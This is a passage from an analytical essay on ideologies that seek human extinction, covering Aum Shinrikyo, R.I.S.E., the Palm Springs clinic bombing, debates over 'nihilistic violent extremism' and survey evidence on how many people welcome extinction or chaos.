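Torres finds that almost no pro-extinctionists have called for omnicide, and that many explicitly forbid any method that would cause suffering, cut lives short or violate people's rights. Those who want extinction in order to prevent suffering oppose omnicide for the same reason, because terrifying and killing eight billion people would cause suffering. Benatar distinguishes a "killing-extinction" from a "dying-extinction", in which people stop having children and live out their lives, and he accepts only the second. Despite his principle against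 creating new people, he thinks it might be right to create some so that the population falls gradually and the last generation suffers less.

How firmly these thinkers reject killing everyone depends on their theory. Benatar thinks that people who are already alive have an interest in going on living, and a more effective weapon would not change that. Knight's movement is voluntary by definition. A strict negative utilitarian, by contrast, opposes killing everyone only because it would probably go wrong or make things worse, and might change their mind if the odds changed.

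The peaceful method also has almost no chance of success. A population that stays below replacement level will eventually disappear, so extinction through childlessness would not need everyone's agreement, but most people would have to keep having few or no children for many generations. Knight admits that his movement will probably fail but says that trying is still the only moral option. The Gaia Liberation Front did not want to depend on anyone's consent, so it appealed to a lone attacker.

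## Has anyone set out to kill everyone?

A few groups and individuals have wanted to kill most of humanity, but nearly all of them expected some people to survive, usually themselves. A man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in 2025 came closest to wanting everyone dead, and he killed only himself. Many other attackers of the 2020s, a large share of them teenagers, have hated people in general, but few seem to have considered ending the human species.

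### Goals and motives

Torres (2023), in *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists*, distinguishes four goals that people willing to destroy the world might have: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, starting a worldwide or apocalyptic war, and causing human extinction. Torres treats these goals as largely independent of motives, so two people could both want extinction for unrelated reasons. The table pairs each goal with a person or group that seems to fit it.

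| Goal | Person or group | Expected or intended survivors |
|---|---|---|
| Kill a large part of humanity | Pentti Linkola | A much smaller population under a strict government |
| Destroy civilisation | Ted Kaczynski, the American "Unabomber" | People living without modern technology |
| Start a final war | The Covenant, the Sword, and the Arm of the Lord, an American militia that hoped a race war would bring Christ back | White Christians |
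| Cause extinction | The Gaia Liberation Front | Nobody |

Only the last goal requires the attackers to die too. Torres (2016), in *Agential Risks*, uses the term "true omnicide" for an attack by someone who wants every other human to die and does not care about surviving. Torres knew of no notable group at the time that had held both attitudes. The Heaven's Gate sect had only the second. In March 1997, 39 of its members killed themselves because they thought the Earth was about to be "recycled" and that a spacecraft would take them to a higher form of life. They expected a catastrophe for everyone else but did nothing to cause it.

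Torres (2016) points out in *Who would destroy the world?* that most terrorists and governments could not achieve their goals if humanity died out. The Irish Republican Army, for example, could not have united Ireland by destroying the world. Torres says the same of the Islamic State, which wanted to rule the Middle East. *Agential Risks*, however, lists the group among movements that have advocated "something along the lines of omnicide". The Islamic State expected a final battle, but its prophecies end with a Muslim victory and God's judgement of unbelievers, so it did not want everyone to die.

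In *Existential Terrorism*, Kallenborn and Ackerman (2023) look for motives rather than goals. They think at least a handful of the world's eight billion people will almost certainly want to exterminate humanity, because of depression, delusion or a private belief system. A group would have a better chance of succeeding than an individual, but all its members would have to share the aim. They conclude that only a few ideologies could unite a group around such a plan, and they identify three.

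Kallenborn and Ackerman use the term "cathartic utopianism" for the belief that a corrupt world must end so that a better one can begin. Many believers expect a chosen few to survive and rebuild. Others accept that all physical life will end but expect souls or some other immortal part of us to continue. Most are waiting for God or aliens to destroy the world, so Kallenborn and Ackerman worry only about those who think they have to do it themselves.

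Another motive is extreme environmentalism, the belief that humans or their civilisation must go so that other species can flourish. Even among people who believe this, many do not seek human extinction. Linkola said he would sacrifice himself by pressing a button if it meant millions of people would die, but that would still have left billions alive. The remaining motive is strong negative utilitarianism, the theory Smart attacked with his world-exploder. When Kallenborn and Ackerman wrote, no violent group or individual had explicitly adopted it.

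### How Aum Shinrikyo gave up on saving the world

Aum Shinrikyo began in Tokyo in 1984 as a yoga group with fifteen followers. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, was a partly blind acupuncturist who came to believe that the god Shiva had chosen him to save the world. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline*, Asahara taught in 1987 that bad karma, materialism and environmental damage were leading humanity towards a catastrophe. He thought Aum could prevent it if enough people became enlightened, and he was still optimistic in August 1988.

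Too few people joined Aum. Members who became monastics had to leave their families, fast and obey Asahara completely, which appealed only to a small minority of young, well-educated Japanese. Aum had perhaps 10,000 members in Japan at its peak, and only about 1,100 of them lived in its communes. In February 1990 Asahara and other members stood for parliament to warn voters of the coming disaster. They all lost badly, the press mocked them, and Asahara blamed a conspiracy.

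That spring Asahara told his followers that it was too late to save humanity, and that only a very few people, those who followed his teachings, would survive the coming apocalypse. Aum began preparing to fight in the final war instead of trying to prevent it. He first predicted that the war would come in 1999, then in 1997 and then in 1995.

### Killing people for their own good

Aum justified murder with a doctrine called *poa*. The word comes from *phowa*, a Tibetan Buddhist practice for guiding a dying person's consciousness towards a better rebirth. Asahara at first used the word for rituals on behalf of members and their relatives who had died.

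In autumn 1988 a member of Aum died during ascetic training, and its leaders hid the death. Another member, Shuji Taguchi, had helped with the cover-up but decided to leave and tell the public. Asahara argued that Aum alone possessed the truth, so discrediting it would give Taguchi karma terrible enough to keep him in hell for aeons. Killing him first, Asahara reasoned, would save him. Members murdered Taguchi early in 1989 and called it *poa*.

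In November of that year members also killed Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer investigating Aum, along with his wife and baby son. One of the killers, a doctor named Tomomasa Nakagawa, later said he had felt elated when Asahara chose him. He took it as a sign that he had risen above ordinary morality.

The argument that killing Taguchi would rescue him could be extended to almost anyone, because Aum taught that everybody who lived in the material world was collecting bad karma and would go to hell without Asahara's guidance. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton, who had talked to many former members, described in an interview with Shainberg a belief that everyone in the world had to be killed to purify it, and that this was an act of compassion. He added that not everybody in Aum believed it so starkly.

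Asahara claimed that killing would benefit the victims by protecting their souls, whereas medieval churchmen had defended killing heretics mainly as a way to protect other people's souls. But his doctrine gave Aum no reason to kill its own loyal members, because they could get rid of their bad karma by training under him. Several former members told Lifton about a vision in which cities burned and fell into the sea while a small group of Aum practitioners went on meditating in a quiet corner. They expected to lead whatever came afterwards.

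### Belief and crisis in Aum's violence

The order of events suggests that Asahara often changed his teachings to fit what had already happened. He had members beaten, and one of them died, before Aum faced serious outside pressure and before *poa* meant killing. He gave the word its new meaning when he needed to silence Taguchi, and he restricted salvation to his followers after voters rejected him. The World Religions and Spirituality Project therefore attributes Aum's turn to violence mainly to problems within the movement. It also notes that senior members competed for Asahara's favour and sometimes suggested people to kill to win it.

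Lifton thinks Asahara was megalomaniacal and paranoid from the beginning, and that he functioned well as long as he controlled everyone around him but fell apart when he lost that control. He rejects the more common account, in which Aum was a typical new religion until hostile parents and journalists drove its leader to violence. Lifton gives Asahara's personality more weight than the crises, but he does not treat the religion as a mere disguise. In his view, Asahara was both a con man and a gifted religious teacher, and the end of the world was an essential part of what Aum meant by salvation.

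The attack that made Aum famous can also be read in two ways. On 20 March 1995, members released nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in the government district, killing thirteen people and injuring thousands. Torres describes this as an attempt to set off the apocalypse, as do Kallenborn and Ackerman. But the police were about to raid Aum's buildings, and police headquarters were next to the station that Aum attacked. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project, Aum was more likely trying to disrupt the raid. Lifton also calls the attack an improvised response to the expected raid, and believes Aum had planned a far larger attack for later that year, meant to start a third world war.

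An earlier attack, which killed seven people in Matsumoto in June 1994, had a similarly practical purpose, since it targeted judges who were hearing a case against Aum. The crises therefore explain fairly well when Aum killed and whom it chose, but not why doctors and other educated people thought they were helping their victims, or why a small religious group was preparing for a world war. The doctrine probably started as an excuse for one murder and then became a reason for others.

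It was also mainly the leadership's doctrine. Most ordinary members knew nothing of the plans for violence, and 80% to 90% of members left after the attack. Those who stayed renounced *poa*. Japan executed Asahara and twelve others in July 2018.

### Sixteen survivors

R.I.S.E., a tiny group in Chicago, planned on even fewer survivors than Aum did. Two young men, Allen Schwandner and Stephen Pera, led it for a few months from November 1971, until the authorities uncovered their plot in 1972. According to a case study quoted in Koerner (2013), *The Rise and Fall of R.I.S.E*, Schwandner believed that humans were destroying themselves and the planet, and that the only way to preserve the environment was to wipe out the human race except for a small group who would live in harmony with nature. The group was to be eight couples, who would then repopulate the Earth. A police informant remembered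 three of the words behind the group's initials, "Reconstruction", "Society" and "Extermination", but had forgotten what the I meant.

The sixteen people to be spared were about one in 240 million of the world's population at the time, so the plan was almost the same as extinction, and eight couples might have been too few to keep the species going. Yet Schwandner's reasons had more in common with those of people who kill an out-group. He wanted everyone who was not like-minded gone because he thought the world would be better without them. An environmentalist who blamed humanity as such would have had no reason to want it to multiply again.

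James Lee blamed humanity as a whole. In September 2010 he took hostages at the Discovery Channel's headquarters near Washington and demanded programmes that would encourage people to stop having children. Police shot him dead. Torres suggests judging such people by asking whether they would press a "doomsday button", and thinks Lee would probably have pressed one that made everybody on Earth infertile. This is plausible, since he risked his life to demand an end to births. Torres also thinks the two students who murdered thirteen people at Columbine High School in Colorado in 1999 would have pressed a button that killed everyone. That is much more of a guess, because they attacked a school they hated and nobody can know how far their hatred extended.

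### The Palm Springs bombing

On 17 May 2025 a 25-year-old man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs. The explosion killed him and injured four other people (Raza and Tucker, 2025, *Suspect in California fertility clinic car bombing left behind 'anti-pro-life' writings*). The clinic happened to have no patients that day, and all the embryos survived. The FBI called the bombing an intentional act of terrorism.

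In writings that investigators attribute to him, the bomber described himself as a promortalist. *Killing for Nothing* (Baumgartner, 2025) notes that he said he preferred peaceful deaths, which is hard to reconcile with using a car bomb. *Setting the Record Straight on Nihilistic Violence*, a Just Security article by analysts at the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, connects him with efilism. The analysts, whose research organisation monitors extremism, write that he saw life as a form of suffering, thought IVF was wrong and believed that bombing the clinic would prevent future suffering.

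His ideas are close to the strong negative utilitarianism that Kallenborn and Ackerman had not found in any attacker two years earlier. He also seems to have had both attitudes that Torres requires for true omnicide, since he was willing to die and thought everyone else would be better off dead. But these attitudes don't establish that he intended to kill everyone, and the bombing looks more like a protest against life than a first step towards ending it. His choice of target fits antinatalism better than promortalism, because closing a fertility clinic prevents a few births and does nothing to make living people die sooner.

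The FBI said his writings contained "nihilistic ideations". The analysts in Just Security disagree, pointing out that he had a clear moral reason for the bombing and despised nihilists. Baumgartner discusses the bombing as part of a wave of nihilistic violence, but he too accepts that efilism is not nihilistic, because efilists believe in a moral duty to end suffering, while nihilists deny that moral duties exist.

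### What "nihilistic violent extremism" covers

American federal law enforcement introduced the term "nihilistic violent extremism" in court documents in spring 2025. *‘Nihilistic Violent Extremism’ Isn’t a Thing* (Clifford, 2026) gives the FBI's full definition. It covers people who commit crimes for "political, social, or religious goals" that come mainly from hatred of society at large and a desire to make it collapse by spreading indiscriminate chaos and destruction. A person can meet this definition without wanting humans to die out, because wanting society to collapse is Torres's second goal rather than the fourth.

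The FBI soon used the label widely. According to PolitiFact, its director, Kash Patel, told a Senate committee in September 2025 that the bureau had 1,700 domestic terrorism investigations and that "a large chunk" of them concerned nihilistic violent extremism. By that December the FBI had more than 350 investigations connected to such groups, according to *Prosecuting Nihilistic Violent Extremism* (2025), a report by NCITE, an American counterterrorism research centre. Many of these investigations concern 764, an online network whose members blackmail children into harming themselves and share the recordings. Canada has listed 764 as a terrorist entity. Manemann (2026), in *Eine neue Herausforderung für die Terrorismusbekämpfung*, argues that some cases of this kind are terrorism but that the phenomenon as a whole should not be equated with it.

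Researchers do not agree on what "nihilistic violent extremism" (NVE) means. *How the NVE Tracker Defines NVE*, from PERIL, an extremism research lab at American University in Washington, sorts existing definitions into four types. They differ mainly in how they treat ideology, which determines whether the Palm Springs bomber would count.

| Type of definition | Role of ideology | The Palm Springs bomber |
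|---|---|---|
| Dismissive | There is no separate phenomenon, only ideological extremists and ordinary criminals | Does not count |
| Restrictive | The attacker has no ideological motive | Does not count, because he had one |
| Conditional | Ideology may be present as decoration or as an excuse | Counts only if his beliefs were an excuse |
| Inclusive | Anyone who wants society to collapse can count, whatever their ideology | Counts if he wanted that |

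PERIL's definition falls between the conditional and inclusive types, and PERIL's database is the main source of figures on this violence. *Beyond Sadistic Exploitation* (PERIL, 2026) counts 210 plots and attacks in 33 countries between 2014 and 16 November 2026, with 228 people killed and 719 injured. The 108 that were carried out killed an average of just over two people each. Cases rose from 8 in 2023 to 69 in the first ten and a half months of 2026. Schools were the target in 146 of the 210 cases.

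These figures do not measure how many people wanted to kill everyone. To enter the database, a case must have led to criminal charges, a court protection order or an attack that the perpetrator did not survive. It must also meet at least one of three conditions: a link to a known group such as 764, inspiration from earlier attackers of this kind, or a professed hatred of humanity and society combined with personal rather than political aims. PERIL can therefore include a boy who copied the Columbine attack even if he never expressed any view about humanity.

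Some of the people in the database also admired killers who targeted a specific out-group. In 22 cases they cited the man who killed six people at Isla Vista, California, in 2014 out of hatred for women, and in 17 they cited the man who attacked two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in 2019. The rise since 2023 is probably real, but part of it may come from better reporting. Police and journalists have had a name for this violence only since 2025, and they may now look for links they would once have missed. PERIL warns that its coding depends on what investigators and journalists disclose.

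### Cases that may not belong

Clifford argues that the term contradicts itself, because a nihilist sees no purpose in anything and an extremist needs a goal. This objection works against the FBI's definition, which requires a goal, but less well against PERIL's. PERIL argues that hatred of humanity can hold a community together much as an ideology does, and that these attackers act whether or not they expect political change.

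A more serious problem is that officials and journalists have used the label for attackers hostile to particular groups rather than to humanity as a whole. After a shooting at the Islamic Center of San Diego in May 2026, several news organisations connected it with nihilistic violent extremism. According to Clifford, the attackers called themselves neo-Nazis and mentioned nihilism only once, as something to fight. The authorities also used the label for a 17-year-old in Wisconsin accused of murdering his parents and plotting to assassinate President Trump. According to the analysts in Just Security, he hoped to start a revolution that would save the white race. Lawfare reports that some scholars and journalists suspect political leaders of using the term to divert attention from white supremacist terrorism.

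First impressions of an attacker's beliefs can also be wrong. *Mixed, unclear, unstable extremism* (Tibby, 2026) examined a similar catch-all category used by the New Zealand Police. Officers reclassified more than half of the people in it within a year, as they learned more about them. The people in the category had no common motive.

### Does No Lives Matter want everyone dead?

The name of No Lives Matter, an online group that grew out of 764, suggests indiscriminate killing, and Baumgartner largely interprets it that way. He contrasts the group with militant accelerationists, who use violence to hasten society's collapse so that a favoured group can rule afterwards. Neo-Nazi accelerationists, for example, want a racially pure state to replace the existing order, but he says that followers of No Lives Matter want only "societal collapse and total annihilation".

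Clifford thinks No Lives Matter is a neo-Nazi accelerationist group that wants society to collapse because it expects white supremacists to do well in the chaos. His best evidence is that the group publicly broke with 764 in 2024, complaining that 764 was too interested in Satanism and the sexual abuse of children and did not follow neo-Nazi accelerationism closely enough. A group that cared only about destruction would have had little reason to object on these grounds. Clifford adds that No Lives Matter and similar groups usually call themselves misanthropic and rarely nihilistic.

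Baumgartner and Clifford disagree about who, if anyone, No Lives Matter wants to survive. Baumgartner's account would place it with the Gaia Liberation Front, which wanted no survivors, while Clifford's would mean that it wants a world for white people and has much more in common with older racist movements. Clifford seems to have the better evidence about the group's stated beliefs. But its supporters may not share those beliefs, and two of the attacks associated with it fit neither account very well.

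In September 2024 and January 2025, two 14-year-old boys in Sweden stabbed strangers, an elderly man and a 55-year-old woman, and livestreamed the attacks to online groups connected with 764 and No Lives Matter. One told police that the network was one of the few places where he had felt he belonged, and that another member had blackmailed him into the attack. The other said he had also wanted to belong. The group had already decided that a less serious crime was not enough for membership. Neither boy seems to have been trying to prepare the way for a white state or to end humanity.

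### Attackers who want an audience

Status seems to matter more than belief to most members of 764 and related networks. Researchers who catalogued 295 arrests in 33 countries between February 2020 and May 2026 found that members gained standing by doing harm and sharing the evidence. Members borrowed Nazi and occult symbols to look dangerous, and some used Nazi imagery although they were not white. Ideology was usually a secondary motive or a justification. The researchers base this conclusion on observing the networks and reading court documents. They did not measure each offender's motives, and they warn against assigning one motive to everyone. They also note that many offenders had first been victims of the same networks.

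Other research suggests the same. Yeo's *Beyond the salad bar* (2026) looked at young people in Singapore, Indonesia and the Philippines who held a mix of Islamist, far-right, far-left and misogynist ideas, often after bullying or romantic rejection. Yeo argues that they wanted to matter, found online communities that presented violence as a way to do so, and only then picked ideas to justify it. If so, disputing their ideas would do little to stop them. PERIL's *True Crime and Gore Networks in NVE Incidents* (2026) found links to communities that celebrate murderers or share violent footage in 146 of 214 incidents, about two thirds. These incidents included other crimes as well as plots and attacks.

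Attackers who express contempt for humanity in general can also have private motives. In December 2024, a fifteen-year-old girl shot several people at her school in Wisconsin, killing two of them and then herself. She wrote of humanity with disgust, but analysts writing in Just Security found that she gave almost entirely personal reasons for the attack. She had also belonged to online communities that glorified mass shooters.

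In 131 of the 210 plots and attacks that PERIL counts, the perpetrators praised or imitated an earlier killer, and in 88 cases they cited Columbine. They posted tributes, copied clothes and marked anniversaries, and presumably many hoped that others would one day do the same for them, which requires other people to be alive. Kallenborn and Ackerman ask who would hear a terrorist's message if every human were dead, and suggest that it might be meant for God, nature or some future species. Those audiences would do little to satisfy teenagers who want fans. The same problem weakens Torres's guess about the Columbine attackers, because they wanted their attack to be as spectacular as the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995, and nobody would have been left to compare the two if they had killed everyone.

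## How rare are ideologies that target everyone?

Fewer ideologies target everyone than target a particular group. Those that target everyone also have fewer adherents and far less power, and they have caused very few deaths. But sympathy for human extinction is more common than the tiny size of these movements suggests. In two surveys, about one American in fifteen said it would be good if humanity went extinct within a century, though some of them may have been joking or not paying attention.

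The table marks a cell "data" where it rests on a count or a documented record, and "judgement" where it rests on somebody's estimate.

| Sense of "rare" | Ideologies that target a group | Ideologies that target everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Doctrines | Too many to list, in most parts of the world (judgement) | About ten named thinkers and groups since 1819 (judgement) |
| Adherents | At least hundreds of millions of people with fanatical views (judgement) | 6% to 9% of people in three small surveys call extinction good (data); committed activists probably number in the thousands (judgement) |
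| Power | Have ruled large states, including Germany and the Soviet Union (data) | No known case of control over a state or an army (data) |
| Deaths since 1800 | About 174 million (data on deaths, judgement on motives) | Between almost none and a few hundred, depending on which attackers count (data on deaths, judgement on motives) |

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* estimates both the 174 million deaths and the hundreds of millions of fanatics. The number of fanatics is the least reliable figure in the table, because many people with fanatical views have never wanted to kill a group.

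### A young idea

Nobody has systematically counted the doctrines that justify mass killing, and the total would depend on what counts as one doctrine. Nazism could be a single doctrine or one of many versions of racial nationalism. People who want humanity to end mostly write books and run websites, so they are fairly easy to find, but a local belief that a neighbouring people must die may never appear in print. A list would probably miss more doctrines that target one group than doctrines that target everyone. It would also miss private belief systems, which a lone attacker could act on without publishing anything.

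One objection to the comparison is that people have had thousands of years to think of reasons for killing their neighbours, but much less time to think about ending the species. *Human Extinction* (Torres, 2024) traces the idea of human extinction back to the Greek philosophers before Socrates, but ancient thinkers who imagined humanity dying out usually expected it to return. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola et al., 2026), which draws partly on Moynihan's history of the subject, dates the secular idea to the Enlightenment. Most religious prophecies before then described a temporary upheaval. Naturalists did not generally accept that any species had died out until after Georges Cuvier showed in the 1790s that mammoths were a separate species from living elephants.

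This objection works well against a comparison with the ban in Deuteronomy, but much less well against a comparison with modern political ideologies, which are no older. Eduard von Hartmann published his plan for ending the universe in 1869, two years after the first volume of Karl Marx's *Capital*. Both books sold well. A late start cannot explain why Marx's followers took power in Russia fifty years after *Capital* appeared, while Hartmann's readers had not even founded a movement by then.

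### What people say about extinction

Coleman and colleagues asked people whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years, "such that no human being will ever live anymore". The explicit wording matters because, as the psychologist Matthew Billet told DW, some people who talk about the end of the world mean extinction, but others mean the collapse of civilisation or even a change that leads to utopia.

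| Sample | Good | Neither | Bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 Americans, July 2022 | 6.5% | 24.9% | 68.6% |
| 143 Chinese, February 2023 | 9.1% | 21.0% | 69.9% |
| 251 Americans, March 2024 | 6.8% | 27.1% | 66.1% |

The "good" column represents only about 42 people. For the largest sample, sampling error alone means the true share could easily be anywhere from 4% to 11%. Calling extinction good is also very different from wanting to cause it. On the other hand, most participants imagined a catastrophe that killed everyone with a great deal of suffering, so someone who would welcome a peaceful end through childlessness, as Les Knight does, might have answered "bad".

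Hostility to particular people seems to be more common. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey about eternal punishment of 1,084 people in six countries. It counted only those who said that we should create hell if it doesn't exist, that evil people should suffer unbearable pain forever, and that at least 1% of humanity deserves this. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, 11% to 14% gave all three answers, and in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, 19% to 25% did. In the survey by Koopmans and colleagues, 18% of believers agreed, without seeing any scripture, that people who do evil in God's eyes should be killed. These questions are too different from the one about extinction for an exact comparison, but all the figures for China and the United States suggest that hostility to particular people is more common.

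Most people think extinction would be bad, but largely because of the deaths. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019), 78% of 183 Americans called it bad when the only other answer was "not bad". British and American participants then compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Those who ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst, said which step was the greater loss. Someone who cares most about the end of the species should choose the step from 80% to 100%, although it involves far fewer deaths. Only 23% of the British participants and 19% of the Americans chose it.

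In another version, the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. The share who thought the last step was greater rose to 47% in Britain and 29% in the United States, though the American increase was not quite statistically significant. When participants read that the survivors' descendants would have a very long and much happier future, the share reached 77% in Britain and 67% in the United States. Many people therefore seem to have no strong attachment to the survival of the species as such until someone describes what it would lose. Still, Coleman and colleagues found that participants on average thought extinction would be bad even if nobody suffered, though they considered a painful extinction worse.

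### Wanting society to burn

Much larger surveys have measured a related attitude, the "need for chaos". *The "Need for Chaos" and Motivations to Share Hostile Political Rumors* (Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux, 2023) defines it as a wish to tear down the existing order and start again. The researchers think it arises when people who care a great deal about status, and are willing to intimidate others to get it, feel that they are losing it. Such people may hope to do better after an upheaval. The researchers tested 11 statements on 1,004 Americans and kept seven for their scale, which runs from 0 to 1. The average score was 0.17, so most people rejected most of the statements.

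Arceneaux, Gravelle and colleagues, in *Some people just want to watch the world burn*, surveyed about 12,250 people in four countries in 2018 and 2019 using the same seven statements. They then grouped respondents with similar patterns of answers. The table paraphrases the statements and gives the average answers of two groups, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

| Statement | "Rebuilders" | "High chaos" |
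|---|---|---|
| I get a kick out of natural disasters in foreign countries | 2.06 | 6.05 |
| I fantasise about a disaster that wipes out most of humanity, so that a small group can start again | 3.48 | 6.09 |
| Society should be burned to the ground | 3.90 | 6.11 |
| I think of our institutions and want to let them all burn | 4.40 | 5.90 |
| We can't fix our social institutions and must tear them down | 4.34 | 5.69 |
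| I need chaos around me because life is boring without it | 2.49 | 5.99 |
| I sometimes feel like destroying beautiful things | 1.29 | 6.57 |

The high-chaos group made up 3% of the British sample, 5% of the American, 8% of the Australian and 10% of the Canadian. The rebuilders, who were angry at institutions but had little desire for destruction, made up another 8% to 13%. For the United States, the two groups add up to the 15% that Science News' *Why some chaos-seekers just want to watch the world burn* describes as desiring chaos.

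Some widely quoted figures are much higher because they count something else. The abstract of an early version of the research, *A "Need for Chaos" and the Sharing of Hostile Political Rumors*, says that chaotic motivations have "some hold" in up to 40% of Americans. *Why do some people want to watch the world burn?* (Elwood, 2021), a podcast interview with Arceneaux, explains that this figure includes people who merely did not disagree with statements expressing those motivations. Raw Story's *Trump's hardcore fans crave 'chaos'* (2019) reports that 24% of more than 6,000 people in the early research thought society should be burned to the ground.

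Agreement was somewhat lower in later polls. In September 2024, about one in five of 1,000 American adults agreed with the statement about letting institutions burn, according to the McCourtney Institute for Democracy's *American institutions? 1 in 5 say “let them burn”*. Seven percent of men and 3% of women agreed strongly. Dannagal Young and Kevin Arceneaux write in Asia Times that each of four statements, including the one about wiping out most of humanity, drew agreement from fewer than 20% of 1,600 Americans in early 2025.

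None of these figures measures support for human extinction. In the statement that comes closest, a small group survives, so it describes the hopes of R.I.S.E. or Aum Shinrikyo better than those of the Gaia Liberation Front. If chaos-seekers want status, as Petersen and colleagues argue, they also need an audience, as the imitators of Columbine do.

It is also unclear how far the answers predict behaviour. Fitz, Stecula and colleagues (2025), in *Mindset to gain?*, asked Americans to choose between a deal with a certain result and a gamble, with jobs at stake. People with a high need for chaos took more risks than others when the choice was about jobs saved, but became cautious when it was about jobs lost. People who really wanted to destroy everything should have gambled both times. A question about jobs is a mild test of that wish, but the result suggests that many people who say they want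 chaos still care about the harm it would cause.

### Careless answers and jokes

False answers are a serious problem for surveys of rare opinions, because they can create the appearance of thousands of supporters for a view that nobody holds. In February 2022, the Pew Research Center asked an online panel that anyone could join whether they had a licence to operate a nuclear submarine, and 12% of adults under 30 said they did. According to *Did people really drink bleach to prevent COVID-19?*, careless respondents tend to answer "yes", and estimates of their share in such panels range from 4% to 30%.

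This makes the need-for-chaos figures doubtful, because agreeing with all seven original statements produces the highest score. Petersen and colleagues added two statements that point the other way and found a similar distribution of scores, which they considered reassuring. But if the new score is a simple average, someone who strongly agrees with all nine statements would still get 0.78 out of 1. Arceneaux and colleagues also identified a "medium chaos" group that answered near the middle of the scale and whose members, in Britain and the United States, tended to admit that they do not take surveys seriously. Both the 2024 and 2025 polls found high scores among young people, but these also call for caution because Pew finds that false answers are especially common among adults under 30.

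Nobody can call extinction good just by saying "yes" to every question, but careless people could still pick that answer at random. If they chose at random among the three answers, a third of them would choose "good", so about 20% of respondents would have to be careless to produce the whole 6.7% in the American samples. That is possible in a poor sample. In one of the studies by Fitz and colleagues, 650 of 3,463 people failed an attention check. But Coleman and colleagues had already removed the 13 Americans who failed theirs in 2022, so carelessness probably explains only part of the result. The Chinese figure is less reliable, because 59 of the 202 people they recruited failed the check, and others may have passed it by luck.

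Jokers are harder to catch because they read the question and choose the most shocking answer. A Dutch survey, *Prevalence, patterns and predictors of paranormal beliefs in The Netherlands*, flagged 2.5% of its respondents as mischievous, compared with more than 20% in earlier research on conspiracy beliefs. Removing suspect respondents can make a survey less accurate. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three screening methods, and one of them, matching respondents to voter files, increased the error because it removed genuine respondents.

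If 2.5% of respondents in the American samples were joking and all of them chose "good", the true figure would be closer to 4%. That would still be millions of people, but this correction is only a guess.

### People who keep quiet

Surveys can also undercount people who want humanity to end, because they may hide their views for fear that the police will visit or that friends will think they are ill. Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that what people say in surveys may not entirely match what they believe. Anonymous surveys reduce this problem, but they miss people who refuse to take part, and those who hate humanity may be more likely to refuse.

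The surveys do suggest that most sympathisers are not publicly visible. If 6.7% of American adults really think extinction would be good, that is more than 17 million people, while the main efilist forum had several thousand members worldwide. Probably few of these people care much about the idea. Some may be environmentalists in a gloomy mood, who would be horrified if anyone acted on their answer. Fear is unlikely to explain most of the difference, because people can join an online forum under a false name.

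Secrecy also limits what a movement can do, because it is hard to recruit people to a cause without mentioning it. A lone attacker doesn't need recruits, so hidden believers matter more for estimating the risk from individuals than for estimating the strength of movements.

### No cases among 116 atrocities

*Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* counts 116 events since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people. As far as anyone knows, none of the perpetrators was trying to kill all of humanity. If something has never occurred in *n* cases, the statistical rule of three puts its underlying rate at no more than about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For these events, the limit is 3/116, or about 2.6%.

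The rule comes from working out how large the share could be before finding no cases would be surprising. If a share *p* of all such atrocities are aimed at everyone, and each atrocity is independent of the others, the chance of finding none among *n* atrocities is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is roughly −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*. If the true share were 5%, the chance of finding no cases among 116 would be only 0.3%. If it were 1%, the chance would be 31%, so the list cannot rule out a share of 1%.

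The calculation is correct but misleading, partly because the events are not independent. The same war, ruler or ideology can cause several of them, and the list of the ten worst atrocities divides the Second World War into three entries. If the 116 events contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, the upper bound rises to 10%.

Rulers also had no weapon that could threaten the whole species before 1945, and it is still doubtful whether a nuclear war would kill everyone. If the 116 events were spread evenly over the period, about 41 would have occurred since 1945, and the upper bound for those alone would be 7%. This correction matters less than it seems to, because people can want to kill everyone long before they are able to. Lack of means does not explain why no government is known to have tried to get as close as it could.

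The most serious problem is that the list includes only events in which the killers succeeded in killing more than 100,000 people, which almost always requires an army or a state. Aum Shinrikyo, R.I.S.E. and the Palm Springs bomber all fell far short of that. If a hundred more groups had set out to kill everyone since 1800 and the police had stopped them all, the list would be the same. The upper bound of 2.6% therefore applies only to large atrocities that succeeded, and we can infer almost nothing from it about how many people have wanted to end humanity or tried to.

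### One capable person

The same bias towards powerful killers shows why the number of believers may matter less than who they are. In the data behind *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, totalitarian and authoritarian governments account for 90% of the deaths. *Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) reports that Kallenborn and Ackerman searched the literature for groups with both the will and the ability to destroy humanity and found none, and that groups with the will usually lacked the ability.

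FJehn also describes a model by Anders Sandberg and Cassidy Nelson of how someone might cause a worldwide biological catastrophe. The attacker must complete a series of steps, such as having a workable idea, testing it, avoiding arrest and carrying it out globally. People with few resources are likely to fail at each step, and a single failure ends the attempt, so Sandberg and Nelson conclude that a few powerful actors are more dangerous than many weak ones.

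To illustrate how strong this effect can be, suppose there are four steps and a weak attacker has a 1% chance of getting through each. The chance of getting through all four is one in 100 million, so a million such attackers would have only about a 1% chance of producing at least one success. One powerful attacker with a 50% chance at each step would have about a 6% chance of success.

Sandberg and Nelson accept that technology could change this by making the steps easier. If a weak attacker's chance at each step rose from 1% to 10%, the chance of getting through all four would rise to one in 10,000, and a million attackers would succeed about 100 times on average. The number of people who want humanity to end would then matter far more than it does today.

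## Can an ideology aimed at some people endanger everyone?

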